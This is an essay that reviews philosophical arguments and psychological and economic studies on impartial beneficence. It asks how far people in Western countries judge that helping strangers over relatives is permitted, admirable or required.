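# Impartial beneficence as a minority view in Western publics

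## What impartial beneficence asks, and what would make it a minority view

Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's well-being matters equally and that each person must promote it equally, even when this requires serious personal sacrifice, and without favouring those close to her. It is central to utilitarianism, a moral theory introduced by Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and defended by John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and, today, Peter Singer. It also inspired effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then act on what they find. The opposite attitude is partiality, which gives extra moral weight to oneself, one's relatives, friends or compatriots.

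Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries over whether impartial beneficence is true, but how many people believe it is a separate question. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, conceded that most people do not judge as he thought they should, but replied that this has nothing to do with whether his conclusion is valid. Likewise, a good argument for a view is no evidence that many people accept it. Counting the people who accept impartial beneficence requires knowing what accepting it involves, and several similar ideas are easy to mistake for it.

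### Neighbouring ideas

Equal moral standing, the idea that every person matters and has the same basic rights, is weaker than impartial beneficence. Sidgwick needed an extra step to get from one to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), he held it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He then added that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally and not merely at some part of it. Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but doubts the second, because each of us also has our own life to live and may have reasons that come from it. Someone who agrees with Nagel can believe in equal moral standing and still put her own children first. The Kantian tradition, according to Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, grounds impartiality in fairness and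 equal respect for persons but also tends to leave open how much partiality is allowed. *The Justification of Associative Duties* reports that some philosophers, however, think duties to family and friends are incompatible with moral equality.

Impartial beneficence also does not guarantee that everyone gets the same treatment. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, but not both. Godwin would save Fénelon, whose writings stood to benefit thousands of readers, even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. Her well-being counts as much as the archbishop's, but his readers' well-being counts too, and that decides the case in his favor.

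Ordinary altruism differs from impartial beneficence in how much it asks and in whom it serves. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that a person may risk her life for a drowning child and yet see no reason to give up an affluent way of life. Another may die for his family, country or religious group, which is an enormous sacrifice but a partial one. By their figures, the median person in the United Kingdom gave £168 a year to charity, on a median salary of about £27,000. Many effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income. A tenth of that salary would be £2,700, about sixteen times the median donation, and even that arguably falls well short of what strict impartial beneficence asks.

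Instrumental harm means harming an innocent person as a means to a greater good for others. Classical utilitarianism accepts it because the theory's only aim is the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally, and it recognises no rule that limits the pursuit of that aim. If killing one person would prevent five murders, and nothing else changed, the theory holds that the killing would be right. Utilitarianism combines the impartial aim with the rejection of such rules, but a person can accept one without the other. Someone may want everyone's well-being to count equally and still regard lying, promise-breaking and harming the innocent as forbidden ways of promoting it. An egoist may follow the rule against killing only when it is convenient and care nothing for the greater good.

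This separation determines which evidence is relevant. For more than a decade, psychologists studied "utilitarian" judgement mainly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which the subject must say whether to kill one person, for instance by pushing him off a footbridge, to save several others. Studies then linked a readiness to kill the one with psychopathic traits, which would be strange if that readiness expressed concern for all humanity. In earlier work, Kahane and colleagues compared answers to such dilemmas with willingness to give money to people in poor countries, rejection of favouritism towards compatriots, and identification with humanity as a whole. They found either no relation or a negative one. The standard dilemmas involve no sacrifice by the person who decides and usually no choice between kin and strangers, so they cannot show how many people accept impartial beneficence.

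### A sibling, a stranger and 1,000 dollars

Suppose a woman has 1,000 dollars to give. Her brother is behind on his rent but will get by, with difficulty. A stranger abroad is in greater need. Suppose the money would do 10 units of good for the brother and 30 for the stranger. Nobody can measure well-being this precisely, but these invented numbers make it clear where the views differ.

Equal moral standing alone implies little about what she should do with the money. She may not cheat the stranger or suppose that his hunger matters less because of his passport, but equal standing leaves open whom she helps with her own savings. It does not oblige her to split the sum or toss a coin. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals from giving them equal treatment. A court that jails every defendant for a year, guilty or innocent, gives equal treatment but does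 not treat anyone as an equal.

A special obligation is a duty owed to someone because of a relationship, such as a parent's duty to a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts such duties with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. If the woman has a special obligation to her brother, she has a reason to help him that a richer passer-by lacks. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Lange writes that someone who can help either a sister or a stranger, but not both, might be required to help the sister even when her need is less urgent. On that view, the woman may be obliged to pay her brother's rent.

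Suppose a person multiplies the brother's 10 units by a weight and compares the result with the stranger's 30. Impartial beneficence requires a weight of 1, while any weight above 3 sends the money to the brother. A woman who gives her brother's good a weight of 2 is partial, but she still sends the money abroad. A survey that offered only this choice would classify her as an impartialist. To tell weak partiality from none, researchers would have to vary the gap in need.

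Under strong impartialism, which holds impartial beneficence to be a requirement, she must send the money to the stranger, even if the figures were 11 and 10. Paying her brother's rent would be wrong. Utilitarians have long tried to soften this. Sidgwick argued that ordinary family duties mostly serve the general good, because people usually know best what their relatives need, and relatives who expect help are hurt when it doesn't come. If effects like these raise the brother's figure above 30, strong impartialism requires her to help him. If the 10 and the 30 already include them, she must still help the stranger, and the fact that he is her brother adds nothing. Peter Railton, a more recent defender, argued that a good utilitarian would cultivate loving dispositions even though they will sometimes lead her to the slightly worse act. On his account that act is still wrong, though she was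 right to become the sort of person who does it.

So we cannot tell whether the giver is impartial just from whether she gives to the brother or the stranger. We also have to know her reasons.

The woman's own interests also count in the comparison. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Applied without qualification, this principle requires her to keep giving past the first 1,000 dollars, until giving more would cause as much suffering to her and her dependants as it relieved. He also offered a milder version, on which she must give up only what has no moral significance, such as new clothes she buys to look well dressed. He thought even this version would transform life in rich societies if people acted on it.

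The stranger also differs from the brother in several ways. He is unrelated, foreign and far away, and the woman may doubt that the money will reach him. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, remarked that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. Doubts about delivery are practical, and a strict impartialist would share them. The moral disagreement is about kinship and nationality, but a respondent who favours a neighbour over a foreigner may not be thinking about either.

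### Permitted, admirable, required

Surveys often ask whether it would be "right" to help the stranger, or whom the giver "should" help. This wording doesn't distinguish between whether favouring the stranger is permitted, admirable or required. Under strong impartialism, it is required, and therefore permitted, and favouring the brother is forbidden. Most other views hold that favouring the stranger meets some of these three descriptions but not all.

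Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Singer observed that his society saw famine relief this way, praising people who gave without condemning those who didn't. He wanted giving to be a duty. A distinction from the Kantian tradition, which *The costs of being consequentialist* applies to ordinary judgement, may partly explain society's attitude. Duties not to do certain things, such as murder, are strict and owed to everybody, whereas duties to help depend on circumstances, so we can always blame someone for murder but not always for failing to help.

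Lange sorts the possible positions by what they permit and require. If partiality is never justified, the woman must help the stranger. If partiality is only ever permitted, she may help either, and she never does wrong by choosing the impartially better option. If partiality towards intimates is only ever a duty, she may not send the money abroad wherever that duty applies. Full partiality, the remaining position, sometimes permits her to do less than the best and sometimes requires her to favour intimates. Lange thinks most people intuitively endorse it. This is a philosopher's reading of common sense, not a survey result, but it shows that someone can object to a gift to the stranger as a betrayal of the brother, which is a much stronger reaction than considering the gift optional.

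Almost everyone could therefore think the gift is permissible, while people are divided over whether it is admirable and hardly anyone thinks it is required. A journalist could then truthfully report either that most people accept helping strangers over family or that almost nobody does, depending on whether "accept" means thinking it permissible or thinking it required.

The problem affects the standard research instrument, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire with five items on impartial beneficence and four on instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues used "right", "required", "should" and "obliged" as near synonyms in the items, citing earlier studies in which such small changes of wording made little or no difference to people's answers. This may be harmless when ranking people from less to more impartial, but it matters when counting strong impartialists, because someone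 can think a gift is right without thinking it is required.

The same paper describes another risk of asking abstract questions. The idea that we should promote everyone's happiness sounds attractive in general terms, but many people drop it when they see what they would have to give up, so agreement with the general idea will overstate support for the view.

### Few people, or few places

In everyday speech, a parochial person favours his own group. Here, a parochial view is one held by few people or in few places, whatever its content. The two cases need different evidence. A view held by one person in twenty in every country would be a minority view found worldwide, while another might be common in Denmark and unheard of elsewhere.

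Most psychological data come from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, for whom Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the acronym WEIRD in *The Weirdest People in the World?* They cite a count of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 percent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. Their review found that such subjects were often outliers compared with other populations. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, judged that psychologists now widely acknowledge the problem but have made little progress on it. A finding about impartiality among Americans therefore can't be generalised to people elsewhere without further evidence.

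A result from an American sample may not hold even for Americans in general. In one leading journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues therefore compared university-educated Americans with other Americans, as well as Westerners with everybody else. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to the WEIRD label because the world does not divide neatly into two kinds of people, and the Association for Psychological Science warns that both WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries vary a good deal internally. A view can thus be held by a small group within a rich country, such as its philosophy departments, and be as foreign to most of that country's citizens as to people abroad.

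Singer called his conclusions "contrary to contemporary Western moral standards" and suggested that they would have seemed less extraordinary at other times and in other places. He cited a passage from Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man owes whatever he has in superabundance to the poor. Aquinas was a thirteenth-century Italian, so the passage is better evidence about other times than about other places. It also concerns the duty to give away a surplus and leaves open whether a stranger matters as much as a brother.

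Three claims follow from these distinctions, and evidence can test each of them.

1. Strong impartialism is a minority view in Western publics. The evidence that counts is what people think a giver must do. Kahane and colleagues write that utilitarians have never been more than a tiny minority, but that remark concerns the whole theory, instrumental harm included, and settles nothing about impartial beneficence alone.

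2. Western publics are no more impartial than others. This needs the same questions put to comparable samples in many countries, as a few global surveys have tried to do. It could be true even if impartiality were popular everywhere.

3. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence, are far from their own publics. Here the comparison is between a circle and its neighbours, and it has to allow for the age and education of the people who join such circles, since a gap between young graduates and the general population might have little to do with the movement itself.

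## How people judge someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative

Psychologists have mostly used vignettes, short stories about an invented person who helps somebody, to study what people think a giver must do. Participants rate the helper's character or say what she should have done. They aren't giving away their own money, so their reluctance to part with it is less likely to distort their answers. But a participant who calls the helper "good" may mean that she did the right thing, that she seems kind, or that he would like her for a friend, and he can believe one of these without believing the others.

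### One person in need, or two

Peter Singer gives 40 percent of his income to strangers through charities. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and said that "it is different when it's your mother". McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) open *What We Owe to Family* with this episode and ask how people would have judged him if he had kept helping strangers instead. They ran five studies with Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

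In one story, John helps a woman carry her furniture into an apartment down the hall. In one version she is a stranger, and in another she is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In the choice versions, both women are moving in, and John helps one rather than the other. Each participant judged every kind of helper, each in a different story. The table gives the average ratings of the helper's moral goodness.

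| Study (participants) | Scale | Only a stranger in need | Only a relative in need | Chose the stranger | Chose the relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (209) | 1–7 | 6.27 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 5.35 |
| 2 (193) | 1–5 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 3.07 | 3.38 |
| 3 (304) | 1–5 | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.02 | 3.45 |
| 4 (305) | 1–9 | 7.73 | 7.63 | 5.80 | 6.35 |
| 5, everyday setting (192) | 1–7 | 6.22 | 6.05 | 4.56 | 5.33 |
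| 5, impartial role (196) | 1–7 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 4.65 | 4.30 |

When only one person needed help, participants thought slightly better of a man who helped a stranger than of one who helped a relative. In everyday settings, this gap was clear in the first two studies and too small to distinguish from chance in the other three, but McManus and his co-authors found it again when they pooled the results. When the helper had to choose between a stranger and a relative, participants in all five studies preferred the one who chose his relative. The effect size d for this preference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, was between 0.35 and 0.64. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

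The reversal makes sense because readers learn different things about John from each story. If only one newcomer needs help, they learn that John gave up part of his day, which is a little more impressive if the newcomer had no claim on him. If two need help, they also learn whom he passed over. Impartial beneficence is a view about this second kind of case, where one person's good competes with another's. Someone can admire every kindness to strangers and still reject impartial beneficence, so praise for charity when no relative is involved is weak evidence that people accept the view. The paper advises anyone who promotes giving to distant people to describe the good the gift does and not to draw attention to what the giver's family loses.

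In the first study, having to choose whom to help lowered the ratings of both men. The average fell from 6.27 to 4.91 for the man who helped a stranger and from 6.07 to 5.35 for the man who helped his relative. Some of the disapproval therefore has nothing to do with kinship, and participants seem to dislike seeing anyone go without help.

These experiments set one stranger against one relative in equal need, and impartial beneficence is indifferent between the two. In terms of the 1,000-dollar example, a weight of 1.01 on the relative's good is enough to tip the choice. The ratings therefore show that Americans in these samples are not strictly impartial on average, but not whether their partiality is slight or strong. McManus and his co-authors chose small favours and distant, estranged relatives, which made a gap harder to find, and they expect larger gaps with closer relatives.

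Half the participants in the fifth study read about people whose jobs require impartiality. In one case, Debbie, a professor, gets e-mails from two students who each want to meet on their only day off, and one is her cousin's daughter. Participants rated Debbie higher when she met the student she did not know (d = 0.28), reversing the preference for helping relatives seen outside such roles. When only one student had written, they thought it equally bad to turn down either. This is still far from impartial beneficence, because Debbie's duty to treat her students equally is itself a special obligation that comes from being their professor. It gives her no reason to abandon them all for needier strangers.

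### What the helper owes

In the fourth and fifth studies, participants also rated how far the helper had "violated or fulfilled" an obligation. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) criticised this question in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*. They argued that it is unclear what "somewhat" fulfilling an obligation would mean, and that participants answered after learning whom the helper had chosen, so their opinion of him could have influenced their judgment of his duties.

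The first experiment with the new design had 611 American participants, recruited through Prolific, another paid-survey site. They read about Bella, who is sitting on a full subway train when an injured woman on crutches gets on. The woman is either a stranger or a sister Bella has not seen in years. Participants first rated how much of an obligation Bella had to give up her seat, from 0 (none at all) to 100 (a great deal). They then learned that she stood up, and they rated her character from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither bad nor good. In the choice version, both women board and Bella can help only one.

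When only one of the women was on the train, participants rated Bella's obligation at 28 on average towards the stranger and 45 towards her sister. When both were on the train, the ratings were 25 and 43. Participants rated Bella's character at 59 if she gave the seat to the stranger and 69 if she gave it to her sister, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A separate group, who read about strangers and cousins, gave closer character ratings of 64 and 68. When Bella had to choose whom to help, participants who saw a larger gap in obligation also tended to see a larger gap in character, with modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The single-person stories showed no such link, which undermines the explanation that people admire help to strangers because nobody owes it.

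A second experiment, with 699 Americans, left out strangers and compared cousins with siblings. Half the participants read about estranged relatives and half about relatives who were like best friends. When only one relative needed help, the average obligation was 52 towards an estranged sibling, 71 towards a close cousin and 75 towards a close sibling. The obligations participants assigned also tracked their guesses about how often the relative would help in future far better than their guesses about shared genes. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that people base the duty on the relationship and its history, and treat kinship mostly as a sign of these.

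Participants who agreed more strongly with the impartial beneficence items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale saw a stronger duty to strangers. In many of the comparisons they also saw a stronger duty to relatives, and the gap between the two duties did not shrink. This surprised the authors, because the scale is meant to measure equal weight for strangers and relatives, though only one of its five items is about favouring those close to us. They suggest that someone can believe in duties to all humanity and still think duties to family are stronger.

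Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues reached a different result in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*. In three studies with a total of 1,716 Americans, people who endorsed impartial beneficence spread their concern more evenly over near and distant relationships. This held for how much care they said one person should show another, how they assigned blame for failures of care, and how much guilt they expressed over such failures. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, because the groups in the subway experiment had about 200 people each, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20 but not a much weaker one. Concern can also become more even without becoming equal. Someone who once gave her sister five times as much weight as a stranger and now gives her three times as much is more impartial but still favours her sister heavily.

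### When the strangers would gain more

An impartialist would pass over a relative because the money or time does more good elsewhere, but the vignettes so far leave this reason out. *Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) builds it into its four studies of how people perceive the morality of effective altruism. A helper can do more good for socially distant people, such as a larger number of people in another country, but only with resources that would otherwise go to a few closer people, such as friends. Participants judged this help less morally acceptable. They also expected it to damage the helper's relationships, which made them less willing to cooperate with the helper. An earlier version (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) included a study without any trade-off, in which participants looked favourably on help to near and distant people alike.

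*The costs of being consequentialist*, by Everett, Faber, Savulescu and Crockett, examines how people judge the character of someone who helps strangers instead of a relative. In the first study, 192 Americans from Mechanical Turk read one of two stories. Janet, an engineer, can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. Susan, a grandmother who has won 2,000 dollars, can pay for mosquito nets in the developing world or have her grandson's car fixed. Each participant read about one decision and the woman's reason for it, which was either her duties or the greater happiness of more people. In the second and third studies, participants judged a partner who had supposedly answered Susan's dilemma. The impartial partner said that the greater happiness the donation could bring was "more important than any duties she has to her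 grandson". Judgments of this partner are about as close as the experiments come to measuring what people think of someone who believes in impartial beneficence.

The table gives effect sizes. Positive numbers mean participants favoured the person who sided with family, and negative numbers mean they favoured the impartial person.

| Rating | Study 1 (192 people) | Study 2 (about 460) | Study 3 (about 235) |
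|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Loyal | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Good friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Good spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Good boss | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Good political leader | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.0 |

Participants in these three studies rated the impartial person as moral as the partial one, but much less loyal, a worse friend and spouse, and an equally good or better president. By contrast, participants in the same paper rated people who endorsed instrumental harm, such as sacrificing an innocent person, as far less moral than those who refused (d = 1.04 in the second study and 1.49 in the third).

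The equal moral ratings are hard to reconcile with those in *What We Owe to Family*, and later papers sometimes blur the difference. The 2021 follow-up cites Everett and his co-authors for the claim that people see such helpers as less moral, but their first three studies did not find this. The designs suggest two explanations. First, John helps one stranger instead of one cousin, so he can't justify his choice by the number of people he helps, while the impartial grandmother protects many families from malaria instead of paying for a car repair. Second, each of McManus's participants judged several helpers in a row, which tends to sharpen small differences, while each participant in the other experiments judged only one person. Helping more people doesn't always excuse the helper, however. McManus and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Hughes in which people thought worse of someone who helped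 several strangers instead of one relative.

### Children

Adults might favour relatives because everyone naturally does, or because they have learned to. Marshall and Gollwitzer (2022), in *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, compared children from about five to ten with adults in five societies, with 1,140 participants. Younger children generally thought that parents, friends and strangers were all obliged to help someone in need, while older children and adults thought the obligation depended on the relationship. *Children’s and Adults’ Reasoning about Prosocial Obligations in Relational Contexts*, a conference summary of four studies with 331 children and 171 adults, starts from the same adult intuition that it may seem mean to refuse a friend who has lost her wallet, but much less so to refuse a stranger.

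Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) use such findings in *When development constricts our moral circle* to dispute the familiar view that children first care about their family and gradually extend their concern to distant people. They argue that in several domains, young children judge more kinds of beings worthy of help or protection than older children and adults do.

A five-year-old who says that a stranger must help has answered a question about one person in need, like the first version of John's story. She hasn't said what a mother should do when her own child and another both need help and she can reach only one. When experimenters asked children to divide things up, in a 2008 study that McManus and colleagues cite, the children steered others towards giving more to family than to strangers. The developmental evidence makes it less likely that human nature alone explains why some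 adults see no duty to strangers, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone starts out believing that strangers and relatives deserve equal weight.

### Permitted, admired, required

Most participants seem to think it permissible to help the stranger. In the first study of *The costs of being consequentialist*, they did not consider either decision morally wrong. Everyday helpers who passed over a relative were rated slightly above neutral (4.91 where neutral was 4, 5.80 where it was 5, and 59 where it was 50). People who helped nobody were rated much lower. In the fourth study, John, who stayed in to play video games while his cousin carried her own furniture, got 4.28 out of 9, which is below neutral. When participants rated whether the helper who chose the stranger had violated or fulfilled an obligation, the average was 5.20 out of 9 in the fourth study and 4.00 out of 7 in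 the everyday half of the fifth, both close to "neither". The question's wording was unclear, a problem raised in the follow-up, but if most people saw a betrayal, we would expect lower scores. Law and his co-authors found that people judged impartial help less acceptable than its alternative, but those people may still have considered it acceptable.

People give less praise for helping a stranger when a relative goes without help as a result. In the subway story, helping a stranger scored 84 out of 100 for praise when nobody else needed help, but 59 when it left the helper's sister standing, which was lower than the score for helping the sister instead.

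Before participants judged anybody, Everett and his co-authors asked them what the woman in the story should do. When the choice was between giving to a charity abroad and helping her grandson fix his broken car, 81, 83 and 79 percent said she should help her grandson, in the first, second and third studies respectively. About four in five people favored the grandson even though mosquito nets or polio vaccines might do far more good than a car repair.

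The remaining 17 to 21 percent is roughly an upper limit on the share of strong impartialists in these samples. Anyone who believes that the woman must choose the greater good should have picked the charity, but so might people who merely think it the nicer thing to do. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a few strict impartialists may have picked the grandson out of doubt that the charity works. Mechanical Turk participants, whose average age in these studies was in the early or middle thirties, are also not a representative sample of Americans, let alone of Westerners.

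People were split much more evenly over Janet's weekend. 55 percent said that she should cheer up her lonely mother, and the other 45 percent chose rebuilding houses for flood victims. This does not show that nearly half of Americans are impartialists about time. In the second study, scores on the impartial beneficence items did not predict how people judged this story, and the researchers suspect that participants did not see it as a conflict between duty and the greater good. The flood victims also lived in the same region, and a lonely weekend is a mild hardship compared with homelessness, so someone with strong family loyalties could still think that Janet should help them.

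The ratings of Bella's duty also count against strong impartialism, since a strict impartialist would give the stranger and the sister the same number. However, the averages do not show how many people did so. In the single-person version, ratings of the duty to a stranger had an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 30. Since nobody could answer below zero, there must have been many answers near the bottom and some very high ones. On average, participants thought Bella had a stronger duty to give a seat to her estranged sister than to a stranger, but not a very strong duty to either.

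People speak of duty most readily when the person in need is a relative. The 2021 paper describes a 2000 study in which Baron and Miller asked about refusing to donate bone marrow to a critically ill patient. People thought the refusal more wrong if the patient was the potential donor's cousin. This resembles the view Lange attributes to common sense, that family sometimes has a claim that strangers lack. Participants did not go as far as Lange, because most did not condemn the person who ignored that claim to help someone else.

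### A rejected standard or a distrusted partner

People may judge impartial helpers less favorably because they reject impartiality as a moral standard. Or they may have no objection to the standard but not want an impartial person as a friend or spouse, since she might be helping strangers when they need her. If the first explanation is right, people should rate her as less moral whatever role she might play in their lives. If the second is right, they should do so mainly for roles in which they would depend on her loyalty.

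The ratings by role support the explanation that people object to impartial helpers because they distrust them. Participants thought the impartial woman less loyal and a worse wife but no less moral, and in two of three studies they preferred her as president. The case of the professor with two students also supports this explanation, because people preferred impartiality in someone whose position called for it. *What We Owe to Family* found that choosing a stranger over a relative lowered ratings of the helper's trustworthiness more than ratings of her moral goodness in each of the four studies that measured both. In the everyday half of the fifth study, the effect sizes were 0.83 for trustworthiness and 0.64 for moral goodness. Law and colleagues describe a similar process, in which the helper's choice damages relationships and that damage makes people reluctant to cooperate with her.

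The distrust is limited, however. In the second of Everett's studies, participants could send up to 30 cents to a partner, knowing that the sum would double and that the partner would decide how much to return. They sent an average of 18.6 cents to the impartial partner and 18.5 to the partial one, and expected the impartial one to return slightly more. In the third study, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats. Of these participants, 71 percent cooperated with the impartial partner and 72 percent with the partial one, yet 62 percent said they would rather have played with someone who sided with family. The players were anonymous strangers, who have little to fear from an impartial partner. Participants doubted whether she would put them first if they were close to her.

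Distrust can't explain all the results. The four in five people who say that a grandmother should pay for her grandson's car are not deciding whether to have a relationship with her. Participants who rated Bella's duties weren't assessing her as a partner either, since they had not yet learned what she would do. Their ratings could have reflected what people usually do rather than what they ought to do, but in the 2020 studies perceptions of obligation still explained moral judgements when the analysis controlled for what participants thought was typical or expected. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) interprets the literature this way, and suggests that people judge an act by how well it fits the norms of the relationship, including the important norm of putting close others first.

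Most participants reject impartial beneficence as a requirement, and the evidence for this does not depend on whom they would like to marry. They do not reject it as a permissible way to live, and they object mostly to the supposed disloyalty of someone who lives that way. Everett and his co-authors suggest why the two attitudes might be connected. They think that people who signalled commitment to others were more attractive partners over the course of human evolution, and that intuitions about duty may have spread partly for this reason. On that account, we call it a duty to help our own family because we want friends and spouses who feel bound to help us even when helping someone else would do more good. Vignettes with modern Americans can show that people prefer such partners, but they can't establish that this preference produced the moral belief.

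Most people expect impartial altruists to make poorer partners, partly for fear of disloyalty. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied real impartial altruists and the people close to them. The partners reported relationships as good as anyone else's. They were also similarly altruistic, so these couples and friends may have chosen each other partly for that trait. Someone who hoped to come first might still be disappointed.

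## How Western publics divide money between near and far

The stories about John, Bella and the grandmother gave the helper an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who slightly prefers relatives and someone who cares only about relatives could therefore give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to let people divide something between the two recipients in any proportion.

In *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021), American respondents each split a hypothetical $100 between a member of one of their own groups, such as a cousin or a neighbour, and a randomly selected stranger. They couldn't keep any of it. They were asked to assume that both recipients were equally rich and that neither would find out who had sent the money. The paper uses "universalism" for how evenly a person treats the two, so a full universalist gives a cousin and a stranger the same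 amount.

### From a split to a weight

A split can be converted into the kind of weight that the woman with 1,000 dollars placed on her brother's good. Suppose a giver attaches the weight α_G to the well-being of the person from her own group and α_S to the stranger's. Suppose also that well-being grows with the logarithm of the money received, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, who put a version of the task to people in 60 countries, show that she will then choose this division:

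share for the in-group member = α_G / (α_G + α_S)

With logarithmic utility, a little extra money is worth one divided by the amount the recipient is already getting. If x is the in-group member's share, moving a little more money to him is worth α_G/x to the giver, but she loses α_S/(1 − x) because the stranger gets less. She stops when the two are equal, and solving for x gives the formula. Someone who gives the in-group member 80% of the money has an α_G four times as large as her α_S, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

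The table converts some splits into weights. The last column applies each weight to the earlier example, in which the money would do 10 units of good for the brother and 30 for the stranger.

| Split (in-group / stranger) | Implied weight ratio | Who gets the 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 to 1 | The stranger |
| 62/38 | 1.6 to 1 | The stranger |
| 75/25 | 3 to 1 | Either |
| 80/20 | 4 to 1 | The brother |
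| 100/0 | No finite ratio | The brother |

These ratios depend heavily on the assumption about well-being. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of the amount, an 80/20 split would imply a ratio of 16 to 1. The formula also assumes that the recipients have no other money. If each already has 3,000 dollars that month and the giver takes this into account, an 80/20 split of 100 dollars leaves them with 3,080 and 3,020, which implies a ratio of only about 1.02. Most respondents probably think only about the 100 dollars, but nobody can tell from their answers. The weights are therefore better for ranking people than for measuring how partial anyone is. The exception is an equal split, which implies on any of these assumptions that the giver weighs the two recipients equally.

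### What Western respondents did

Enke and colleagues surveyed 6,591 Americans in 2019. Each made 16 decisions about how to divide money between two people. Ten decisions paired a member of one of the respondent's groups with a random American, one paired a random American with a random person from anywhere in the world, and five paired two foreigners, only one of whom shared something with the respondent, such as a language. On average, respondents gave about 62 dollars to the person closer to them and 38 to the other, a weight of 1.6 under the formula.

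When one of the recipients belonged to a group of theirs, American respondents split the money equally in 27 percent of decisions. At most 27 percent of the sample can therefore have been consistent universalists, who always split equally. Equal splits were much more common when respondents divided money between two random strangers. Nearly 70 percent chose an equal split in that case, even though an unequal one would have produced a larger total.

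Respondents who favoured one group, such as cousins, also tended to favour others, such as people of the same race or religion, so the task seems to measure a general attitude to closeness. Differences between respondents explained 31 percent of the variation in answers, differences between groups explained 8 percent, and particular people favouring particular groups explained a further 36 percent. Older and more religious respondents were slightly less universalist. Ten additional years of age went with 1.1 dollars more for the in-group.

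The average of 62 dollars probably understates how partial people are, because the researchers left out close family and close friends. They did so because a pilot had shown that respondents hardly differed in how much they favoured these people. The nearest relatives in the task were extended family, such as cousins, so we can learn little from the average about how a parent would divide money between her child and a stranger.

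*Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2022) reports results from the same summer, when about 11,000 people in several rich countries did the task. The share that went to the more distant person averaged 38 percent in Australia and Sweden, 39 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Germany and 41 percent in France. These figures combine money with "trust points", which respondents divided to show whom they trusted more not to cheat them. Distrusting strangers is different from caring less about them, so the averages measure moral weight only roughly. They are still close, given how much these countries differ in their welfare states and religious habits.

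All these decisions involved hypothetical money, which is easy to give away. To test whether this mattered, the economists had 273 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk do a shorter version twice, a week apart, once with hypothetical money and once with a chance that their decisions would be paid out. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.50 after a correction for measurement error. Another 79 people made the paid decisions twice, and their answers correlated at 0.45. Hypothetical answers therefore predicted paid ones about as well as one set of paid answers predicted another. That is a respectable result, but the benchmark is low, and a correlation only shows that people who were more universalist in one version tended to be more universalist in the other. It would be just as high if everyone gave strangers 10 dollars less when the money was real.

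The other check compared the answers with what respondents said they had donated over the past twelve months. Each extra dollar (or trust point) that a respondent allocated to strangers went with about 0.9 percent more reported giving to global charities, 0.9 percent less to local community organisations and 4.9 percent less to local churches. In their later paper, Enke and colleagues call these "real donation decisions", though the respondents had reported the amounts themselves. Universalists did not give more in total. If anything they gave slightly less, but that difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for things like age and income. This makes it harder to see them as impartial altruists, since we would expect people who feel bound to promote everyone's well-being to give more, not only to choose different charities.

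Universalists also reported having fewer friends, seeing them less often and feeling lonelier. The partners and friends of real altruists did not report worse relationships. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns how many close relationships people have and the second how good they are. Loneliness may also come before universalism, since someone with few friends has fewer people to favour.

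### What an equal split leaves out

Someone who accepts impartial beneficence should split the money equally in this task. The recipients are equally rich and money has diminishing returns, so an equal split does the most good. Sidgwick's point about disappointed relatives doesn't apply, because the cousin will never know that anyone had a choice. An uneven split is therefore decent evidence that a person does not accept impartial beneficence.

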